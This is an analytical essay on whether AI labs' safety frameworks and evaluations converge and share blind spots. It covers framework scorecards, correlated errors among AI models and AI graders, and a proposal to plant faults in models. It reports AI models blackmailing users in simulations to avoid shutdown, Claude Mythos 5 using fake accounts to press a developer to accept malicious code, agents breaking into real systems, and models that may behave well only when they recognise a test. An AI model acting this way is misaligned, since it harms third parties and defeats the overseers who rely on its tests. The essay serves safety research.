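METR didn't score the frameworks, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the study at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

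Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose ambitious criteria and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best mark any company had achieved on each criterion. This score, which they call the "peer ceiling", was 54%. As a simplified example, suppose one lab scores 60% for audits and nothing for emergency drills, while another scores nothing for audits and 60% for drills. Each averages 30%, but a lab that copied the first lab's audits and the second lab's drills would average 60%.

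The peer ceiling therefore gives some indication of how alike the frameworks are. If all twelve were identical, it would equal every company's own score. The table compares the ceiling with the highest company score in each of the study's four parts.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
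| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Companies differ most in governance, where they could learn the most from each other. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver have risk committees on their boards, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. No company does all of these. The gap between the best company and the ceiling may be somewhat overstated, because marking involves judgement and the highest of twelve uncertain marks will tend to be too generous in some cases.

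Copying would also achieve little in risk analysis, where a lab that borrowed every good idea from the others would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that labs have yet to adopt governance practices long used in other industries, such as risk committees and auditors, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If they don't, ranking labs against each other can't spread them, though it can still help spread risk committees.

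SaferAI, which marked the frameworks, also helped write G42's, which came third with 24%. G42 got 90% each for its risk committee, its outside audits and its description of how secure its model weights must be. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and G42's overall mark is low. Still, when the same organisation helps write a framework and then marks it, a company can converge on that organisation's preferences without having to guess them.

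Those who compare labs use different criteria, however. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the site AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered other things the labs do. A lab that wanted to please both would get conflicting advice, so having several comparers with different criteria should weaken the pressure to conform.

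The marks are for written promises, and labs may do more or less than they have promised. Anthropic described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for them because the practice might since have ended. xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A lab can also get a good mark for a threshold that is much too high to be useful, because the study checked whether labs described a process, not whether the process was any good.

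### Three common gaps

Almost no company commits to looking for dangers that aren't already on its list. Nine of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for this, and the rest scored at most 10%. One way to look is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm in any way they can think of. Meta is a partial exception, because it plans workshops on new threats and says it will design tests for those it finds.

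This gap matters most for shared blind spots, because a danger missing from every list may go untested at every lab. OpenAI handled this better in an early version of its framework than it does now. It promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and warned that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Google DeepMind now says it continues to assess whether other areas could bring severe risks, but doesn't say how.

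The companies also don't say how much risk they would accept. A measurable limit might be a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year that a lab's models help cause an incident with over 1,000 deaths. If the lab estimated the chance at 1 in 2,000, an auditor could tell that it was over its limit. No company in the study gave both a probability and an amount of harm. xAI came closest to specifying the amount, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company gave a probability with these figures, so no one can use them to determine when to stop.

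OpenAI has since begun to estimate the probability and severity of some risks, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. But it still promises only to keep them within "acceptable levels", and gives no number. Anthropic instead asks for "a strong argument" that its models are safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

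Companies' plans to reduce risk were weakest on measures against loss of control, where the median score was 6%. Anthropic promised to make a case that its models were safe but didn't explain how it would do so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching the problem. OpenAI listed properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out severely harmful tasks on its own, but didn't explain how to ensure a model has them.

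The labs have since described this danger in more detail, but they still have few specific measures that an outsider could check. Google DeepMind added a level for models that may be stealthy enough to undermine human control. Anthropic now has a threshold for models that could secretly sabotage important work, and plans to limit and monitor what its models do inside the company. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control but calls most of them exploratory.

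This gap partly reflects the state of the science. If nobody knows how to guarantee that a model won't deceive its developer, no lab can honestly include that guarantee in its framework, whether or not anyone compares the frameworks. The other two gaps are harder to excuse, because researchers have published methods for open-ended red teaming, and a lab can choose how much risk it will accept even if it can't yet measure that risk well.

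### Cyber thresholds side by side

The labs' thresholds for cyberattacks differ more than their thresholds for biological weapons. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Lab and level | What a model must do to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Remove an obstacle to larger-scale attacks, by carrying out whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically |
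| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (since February 2026) | No threshold |

OpenAI judges a model by what it can do, while Google DeepMind judges it by how much harm would result. A model that can automatically break into a kind of system few important organisations use could reach OpenAI's "High" level without adding enough harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold. The reverse could happen if a model gave a little help to a very large number of criminals without automating any whole attack, because the total harm might be severe even though no single ability looked remarkable.

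So if both labs tested both models, each threshold could catch something the other missed. Anthropic's missing threshold is also a difference between labs, but it doesn't help catch anything.

Meta uses another kind of threshold. One of its scenarios is a model that breaks into a large company's well-protected network from start to finish, but the threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the attack. The model could therefore meet the threshold if Meta released it first, but not if a competitor had already released one with the same abilities.

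OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that in September 2026 the company decided a new model, Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had a similar level in the framework versions that Anterola and colleagues compared. An equally capable Google DeepMind model would probably have crossed that company's single cyber threshold, but a much weaker model would have crossed it too.

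Anthropic did not restore its cyber threshold in version 3.4 of its framework, and Google DeepMind kept cyberattacks as a category in version 3.1 of its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, doesn't mention any change to Google DeepMind's cyber threshold in its list of what is new.

### Where the likeness came from

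Much of the similarity predates the comparisons. OpenAI still credits METR's 2023 proposal in its document for regulators. The first edition of METR's catalogue, published in August 2024, covered only three frameworks. All three labs had already set capability thresholds, planned tests for them and tied safeguards to the results, so the catalogue can't have caused that shared structure.

The Seoul promises of May 2024 then spread the idea to more companies. Each company promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. But by METR's count, three of the twelve companies with a framework still had no capability thresholds, so even a fairly specific public promise didn't make all the companies do the same thing.

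The labs also read each other's documents. Google DeepMind writes that the wider discussion about frameworks informed its own, and a footnote cites METR's collection, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's announcement of its revised framework and the Frontier Model Forum's reports. Anthropic said in 2024 that its goal was to offer an example from which others "might draw inspiration", a statement still on its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers who move between labs probably carry ideas with them too, but a framework rarely shows who drafted which clause.

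The law is the clearest cause of the frameworks' recent similarity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A year later, in its document for regulators, OpenAI listed the four risks that signatories to the EU Code agree to assess: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In that document, OpenAI also lowered its threshold for severe harm to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows the laws of California and New York. OpenAI says it wrote the document to meet California and EU requirements.

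This convergence may be superficial. OpenAI kept its own framework alongside the new one, so it now has two definitions of severe harm. Anthropic also published a separate document for regulators, and in its main policy it declines to adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk. Someone who compared only the documents for regulators would probably find the labs more alike than someone who compared the policies the labs wrote for themselves.

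A gap in the early frameworks could spread through legislation, even if no one ranked the labs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. If the early frameworks left something out, lawmakers who started from them may have left it out too, and companies writing their first framework under those laws may then have repeated the omission.

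### Google DeepMind's revisions

If labs change their frameworks in response to being graded, later versions should start to fix what the graders criticised. Google DeepMind is a useful case because it published versions of its framework shortly before and after Stelling and colleagues' study.

| Date | Event | Levels of risk | Competitors' safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Version 2.0 | Two cyber thresholds, with numbers | No role in judging risk |
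| September 2025 | Version 3.0 | One cyber threshold, without numbers | May help justify a release |
| December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues' study | Low mark for having mostly single thresholds | Lower mark because of the new clause |
| April 2026 | Version 3.1 | Lower levels added for weapons and for stealthy models | Clause kept, with an example |

Four months after the study, Google DeepMind added lower levels, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had. This looks like a response to the criticism, but Google DeepMind may also have been responding to the EU Code, which calls for measurable tiers of risk, or have wanted a level closer to the smaller harms in California's law. It also defined its new level for weapons differently from its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic set their levels by how capable the model is, whereas Google DeepMind's new level differs from its old one only in covering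 "significant" rather than "severe" harm.

The company also kept the clause on competitors, although the study had lowered its score for that clause. If the company was trying to raise its score, it did so selectively. That would make sense if adding a level required little of it, while dropping the clause might have forced it to hold back a model.

Labs and the people who compare their frameworks can also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to focus on the most critical threats. Stelling and colleagues described the same definitions as less precise, partly because the old ones had included numbers. For example, version 2.0 referred to doubling the speed of AI progress compared with 2020–2024, but version 3.0 used only "historical rates" for the comparison.

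Two other labs moved away from what the study rewards. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify the police immediately of certain threats. By August it had dropped the outside tests and said only that it "may notify" the police. Anthropic scored highest in the study, but two months later it stopped promising to pause unilaterally and to specify future safeguards in advance. It would probably lose marks for both changes, though it might gain some for its new public reports on risk. Stelling and colleagues welcomed its detailed explanation of its reasons.

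None of these changes fits well with the idea that labs are converging to get high scores. Public scores may have been too weak an incentive so far. If regulators or auditors start using the same criteria, labs will have more to lose from ignoring them.

Comparisons may still spread particular ideas. The GovAI commentary recommended that other companies consider lower levels like Google DeepMind's, and that Google DeepMind consider publishing risk reports like Anthropic's. If both happen, the labs will become more alike by adding practices they lacked, without having to give up any of their own.

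### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Labs could also become alike by lowering their safeguards together. Several judge their own models partly by what competitors do. Anthropic used to allow itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind gives the example that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards.

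Suppose three labs have equally capable models, whose safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 80% of attackers. If each lab only has to match the weakest, all three can weaken their safeguards to 80%. If a fourth lab then releases a similar model whose safeguards stop only 50%, the other three can drop to 50% too. Stelling and colleagues warn of this danger. This rule doesn't require the labs to strengthen their safeguards again until the weakest competitor improves.

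The labs' reasoning is right if the attackers who get past the weakest safeguards are the only ones who could get past any of them. In that case, 20% of attackers succeed somewhere whether or not the two stricter labs relax. But if different attackers get past different safeguards, independently of each other, the share who succeed somewhere rises from 32% to 49% when the stricter labs relax. A lab that wants to rely on its competitors' weakness should therefore show that its own safeguards would fail against much the same attacks as theirs.

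Google DeepMind can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models. But matching others doesn't make a model safe if their protection is poor. The outside review of the New York Fed criticised its supervisors for much the same habit.

Anthropic makes a serious argument for such clauses. It writes that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research at the forefront. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The newer version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

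Anthropic also made it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that others are already creating the risk, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the company's risk report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', and it promises to admit when its models pose a large risk in absolute terms.

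Some clauses in Anthropic's framework encourage stronger safeguards. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed the result, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The commitment is to match the result rather than copy the method, so it needn't create a shared blind spot.

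Anthropic makes a stronger promise about models that can do most of the work of AI research. It will delay such a model until its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors', but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has serious safeguards. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, there is only a 41% chance that all four will. The promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive, though a separate promise to delay applies if Anthropic is clearly in the lead.

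The clauses also give labs a reason to compare themselves with each other even if nobody else does, because a lab can't judge how much risk its release adds without knowing how well other models resist misuse. Better public comparisons would make it easier to catch a lab exaggerating how weak its competitors' safeguards are, but labs could also use them to work out how far they could lower their own.

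### What would tie a common gap to comparison

When every framework lacks the same thing, comparison is only one possible reason. The labs may have lacked it from the start, or it may be too difficult or too expensive. None of the companies ever had good versions of measurable limits on risk or proven measures against loss of control, so these gaps seem to have one of those other causes. At most, comparison might have discouraged someone from inventing them.

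OpenAI's search for unknown risks is a better candidate, because OpenAI once had it in writing and then dropped it. METR's nine common elements don't include such a search, so someone using the list to revise a framework might have cut the search as an oddity. But there is no direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues also give marks for looking for unknown risks, which would have given a lab that wanted a good score a reason to keep the search.

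Drafts or internal messages could show that comparison led a lab to drop a particular clause if they recorded that staff cut it because it earned no marks or because no other lab had it. Labs could make such reasons easier to see by explaining each deletion in a public list of changes.

Researchers could track which practices disappear across the labs as a group. An organization that compares frameworks could write a new set of criteria, choose half of them at random, and publish only those. If labs then dropped practices covered by the unpublished criteria more often than those covered by the published ones, publication would be having an effect, though perhaps only by protecting the listed practices. Researchers could use companies that nobody had graded to estimate how often practices disappear anyway. If graded labs dropped 20% of their unlisted practices in a year and otherwise similar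 ungraded companies dropped 5%, comparison would probably have caused most of the difference.

OpenAI's rewrite will provide more evidence about the effects of comparison, but those effects will be hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI began the rewrite after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would be a good reason to search for unexpected dangers even if no comparer had asked for it. On 30 November 2026, the company also proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. If other labs' next frameworks resemble OpenAI's, the labs may be following that proposal rather than responding to a ranking.

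## Whether the labs' evaluations miss the same dangers

A safety framework can list a danger that the lab's tests can't detect, so labs with different frameworks may still share a blind spot. Whether they do depends on how they design their tests, who else checks their models, and how much the testers and their tools have in common.

### Who tests whose models

The table combines METR's list of its published work with tests that Anterola and colleagues described. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. Labs and testers keep much of this work private, so someone may have done a check even where the table shows a dash.

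| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory protocols | Several models | No | No |
| Cyber: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | — |
| AI research: METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up the lab's own work | October 2026 | — | — |
| METR's tests before release | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | — |
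| METR's attempts to defeat the monitoring of AI agents inside the lab | March 2026 | October 2026 | — |
| METR's joint assessment of several companies | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | Early 2026 |
| METR's reviews of the lab's own risk reports | Five since October 2025 | — | — |

METR is the most common link between the labs' evaluations. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR says it also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR is wrong about how an agent would escape control, the mistake could affect its work at all four companies and perhaps the work of some of their regulators. But METR's checks add to the labs' own, so dropping them would not make the labs safer.

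Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. A shared weakness in the tests does less harm when an inconclusive result leads to more safeguards than it would if labs added them only after a test had proved the danger.

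Models can also become too capable for many labs' tests at about the same time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If the best models from three labs all get nearly full marks, none of the labs can tell how much more its model can do, even if each lab wrote its own questions.

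### Separate teams, same mistakes

Engineers have tried to protect critical software by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the answer most of them give. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three runs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran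 all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, given how often each version failed. Three or more failed together 704 times, compared with an expected rate of less than one such case in a million inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

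About half of the faults affected more than one version, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the shared faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest.

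Test designers probably also find the same things hard to measure. It's much easier to write questions about a pathogen than to measure whether a beginner could grow it, so several teams might leave hands-on skill out of their tests without having seen each other's work.

The programmers in the experiment were students, their programs were about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would hold for other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Variety may still help, since no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed together, and a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. With only three or five labs, there is much less room for shared errors, because two or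 three labs would be enough to form a majority.

### Language models that err alike

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. But different AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

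Models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer will attract people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough comparison between the two. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The people answered different questions, so the exact difference means little, but it's large enough to suggest that asking a second model adds less than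 asking a second person.

A majority vote can therefore hide a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the majority often outvoted a correct model. Labs comparing their conclusions about a danger should likewise find out why one lab disagrees before siding with the majority.

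### AI models that grade and monitor other models

Labs use AI models to check AI models because people can't read everything the models produce, and this makes shared errors matter more. In 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work for signs that the models had reached the internet during tests. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's main assessment of the dangers from its models, also includes a section in which Claude reviews the argument about misalignment.

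A model that grades another without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with three wrong options, and gets 70 right. The grader would have got 80 right, and both are wrong on 15. The grader accepts the 65 correct answers it agrees with, but rejects five correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. If the two pick the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 questions, the grader also accepts five wrong answers and gives the correct score of 70. If they agree on 60%, as the models in the first set did, it accepts nine wrong answers and gives a score of 74.

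Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking correct answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time already agree on at least 81% of questions. So they used:

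similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured similarity between models on a scale where zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Nine models graded answers from 39 models to difficult questions, and they tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models were also more similar to the graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a grader from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

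Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. This could make grading less reliable just as people come to depend on it more. They also found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker one's answers when the two were less alike.

Using more graders helps less than one might expect. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

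effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For these nine judges, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas we would expect less than one if their errors were independent.

Choosing a grader from another company may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Leading models and models with published weights shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. A lab could therefore add a model with published weights to its panel, but those models were less accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

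These experiments measured mistakes on exam questions, forecasts and marking, not failures to notice a dangerous act. A monitor might easily recognise sabotage by a model that shares most of its mistakes about law. But the results are a good reason not to count a second AI monitor as an independent check until someone has measured how often both monitors miss the same thing. For important cases, a lab could have a person check whenever either monitor objects, although this would produce more false alarms.

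### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. This could weaken many labs' tests at once, even if the tests had nothing else in common. The labs would all get reassuring results, so comparing those results would not reveal the problem.

An incident in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge from results whether labs' evaluations miss the same dangers. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's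 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the Institute disagreed about why. The models might have been better trained or more aware that they were being tested.

If training explains the improvement, other labs can learn from what Anthropic did. But if the models did better because they recognised the tests, the results are weak evidence of how the models will behave in real use, and other labs should doubt similar improvements in their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

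In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) notes that companies report results on tests of whether their models are well behaved, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Labs could therefore easily measure this danger in different ways and still all be wrong.

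Models from different labs sometimes misbehave in similar ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe earlier experiments in which models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes tried to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. All of these experiments were simulations, and a model that recognised this might act differently in real use.

### What a second look has found

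In the few published cases, outsiders who reread a lab's evidence mostly found weaknesses in the lab's argument, while those who used a different method were more likely to find new facts.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk.

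Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have found this problem, but Anthropic already had the examples. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't run new tests that might have revealed a danger unknown to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but made no cuts.

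For its next review, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research, METR had much more access, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For this kind of question, having someone else interpret the evidence can matter as much as running a different test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

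Anthropic published the assessment without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the omission prevents other labs from checking whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

METR used a different method. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts found several weaknesses that METR described as novel. It would be useful to know how many of OpenAI's weaknesses Anthropic also had, which would directly measure a shared blind spot.

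The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise was also a new test, not just a new reading of Anthropic's evidence. It showed that Mythos 5 would do things that affected real people. But the underlying tendencies were not entirely new to Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both in reports on earlier models. So Anthropic's own tests had found the tendencies, but the findings had not led it to prevent what happened.

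Sometimes a lab finds what it missed just by preparing for an outside review. Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during cyber tests. All three happened because the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these records while collecting material to send to METR, and found a fourth incident from the same partner's tests before METR had read the files. A shared supplier could also cause correlated failures. If several labs had bought the same faulty environment, their models could all have reached the internet in the same way.

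OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, with different people and different methods. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than Claude models or OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Claude models avoided many factual errors by declining to answer, which they did in up to 70% of cases on one test. But they were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards.

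The exercise found differences between the models, but it didn't measure how often one lab catches what another has missed. To measure that, each company would have had to list in advance the problems it already knew about. Because staff used their own company's tests, the results also don't show whether they found a new problem because their test was better or because they were more suspicious. Anthropic's staff could have separated these explanations by rerunning OpenAI's tests on OpenAI's models before running their own.

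### Finding shared misses with planted faults

No one has yet published an estimate of how often AI labs miss the same danger. Some failures were specific to one lab. For instance, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But a list of known failures leaves out the dangers that everyone has missed.

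One could try to estimate how many problems the labs have all missed from how much their findings overlap. Suppose Lab A finds 40 problems in a model, Lab B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. A has found 80% of B's problems, so if the labs search independently, A has probably found about 80% of all problems. That puts the total at about 50. Together the labs have found 46, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish. But if both labs tend to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones, as critics of comparison worry, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

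Waiting for real disasters also won't show whether the labs' evaluations miss the same dangers, because serious failures of AI tests should be too rare to count. Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently.

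Researchers could get around this by planting faults. An independent body could make 120 altered copies of an open model and hide one fault in each of 100 of them. The faults should be harmless stand-ins for real dangers, such as skill at an invented laboratory procedure or a tendency to introduce errors into one kind of computer code. The other 20 copies would have no planted fault, so that a lab couldn't get a perfect score by reporting a fault in every copy. Three labs would then test all the copies without contacting each other, using their usual methods and the same amount of time and computing power.

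If each lab missed 20 of the 100 faults and the misses were independent, the number of faults missed by all three would average 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.8. If all three missed the same eight faults, that would be ten times the expected number. Four or more shared misses would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so 100 faults would be enough to detect a strong effect.

To find the cause, the organisers could then ask METR to run one lab's tests on the copies whose faults the lab had missed, and ask the lab's own staff to run a competitor's tests on them. The lab would mainly need new evaluators if METR found many more faults with the same tests, and new methods if its own staff found more with the competitor's tests. If neither change helped, the faults might be too hard to find with any current method, like the parts of the radar program that many students got wrong.

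The experiment's organisers can plant only faults they can imagine, and these may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Labs would probably also try harder than usual if they knew about the experiment. Both problems make the absolute numbers doubtful, but comparisons over time would be more reliable if the organisers prepared new faults of similar difficulty each year.

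Such repeats could also test the critics' main claim directly. The organisers could run the experiment before and after a comparer began grading the labs' tests, and include similar companies that nobody graded. If the graded labs then each missed fewer faults but missed more faults in common, while the ungraded companies changed little, the comparison would probably have improved each lab's tests and made their blind spots more alike.

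## What to standardise and what to leave to each lab

An experiment with planted faults would take a year or more, and several organisations will have started comparing AI labs by then. Those organisations have to decide now whether labs must report results in the same way, reach the same level of safety, or use the same tests to check it. Labs that share only a reporting format can still look for danger in their own ways, whereas a shared test can give them all the same blind spot.

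### Report formats

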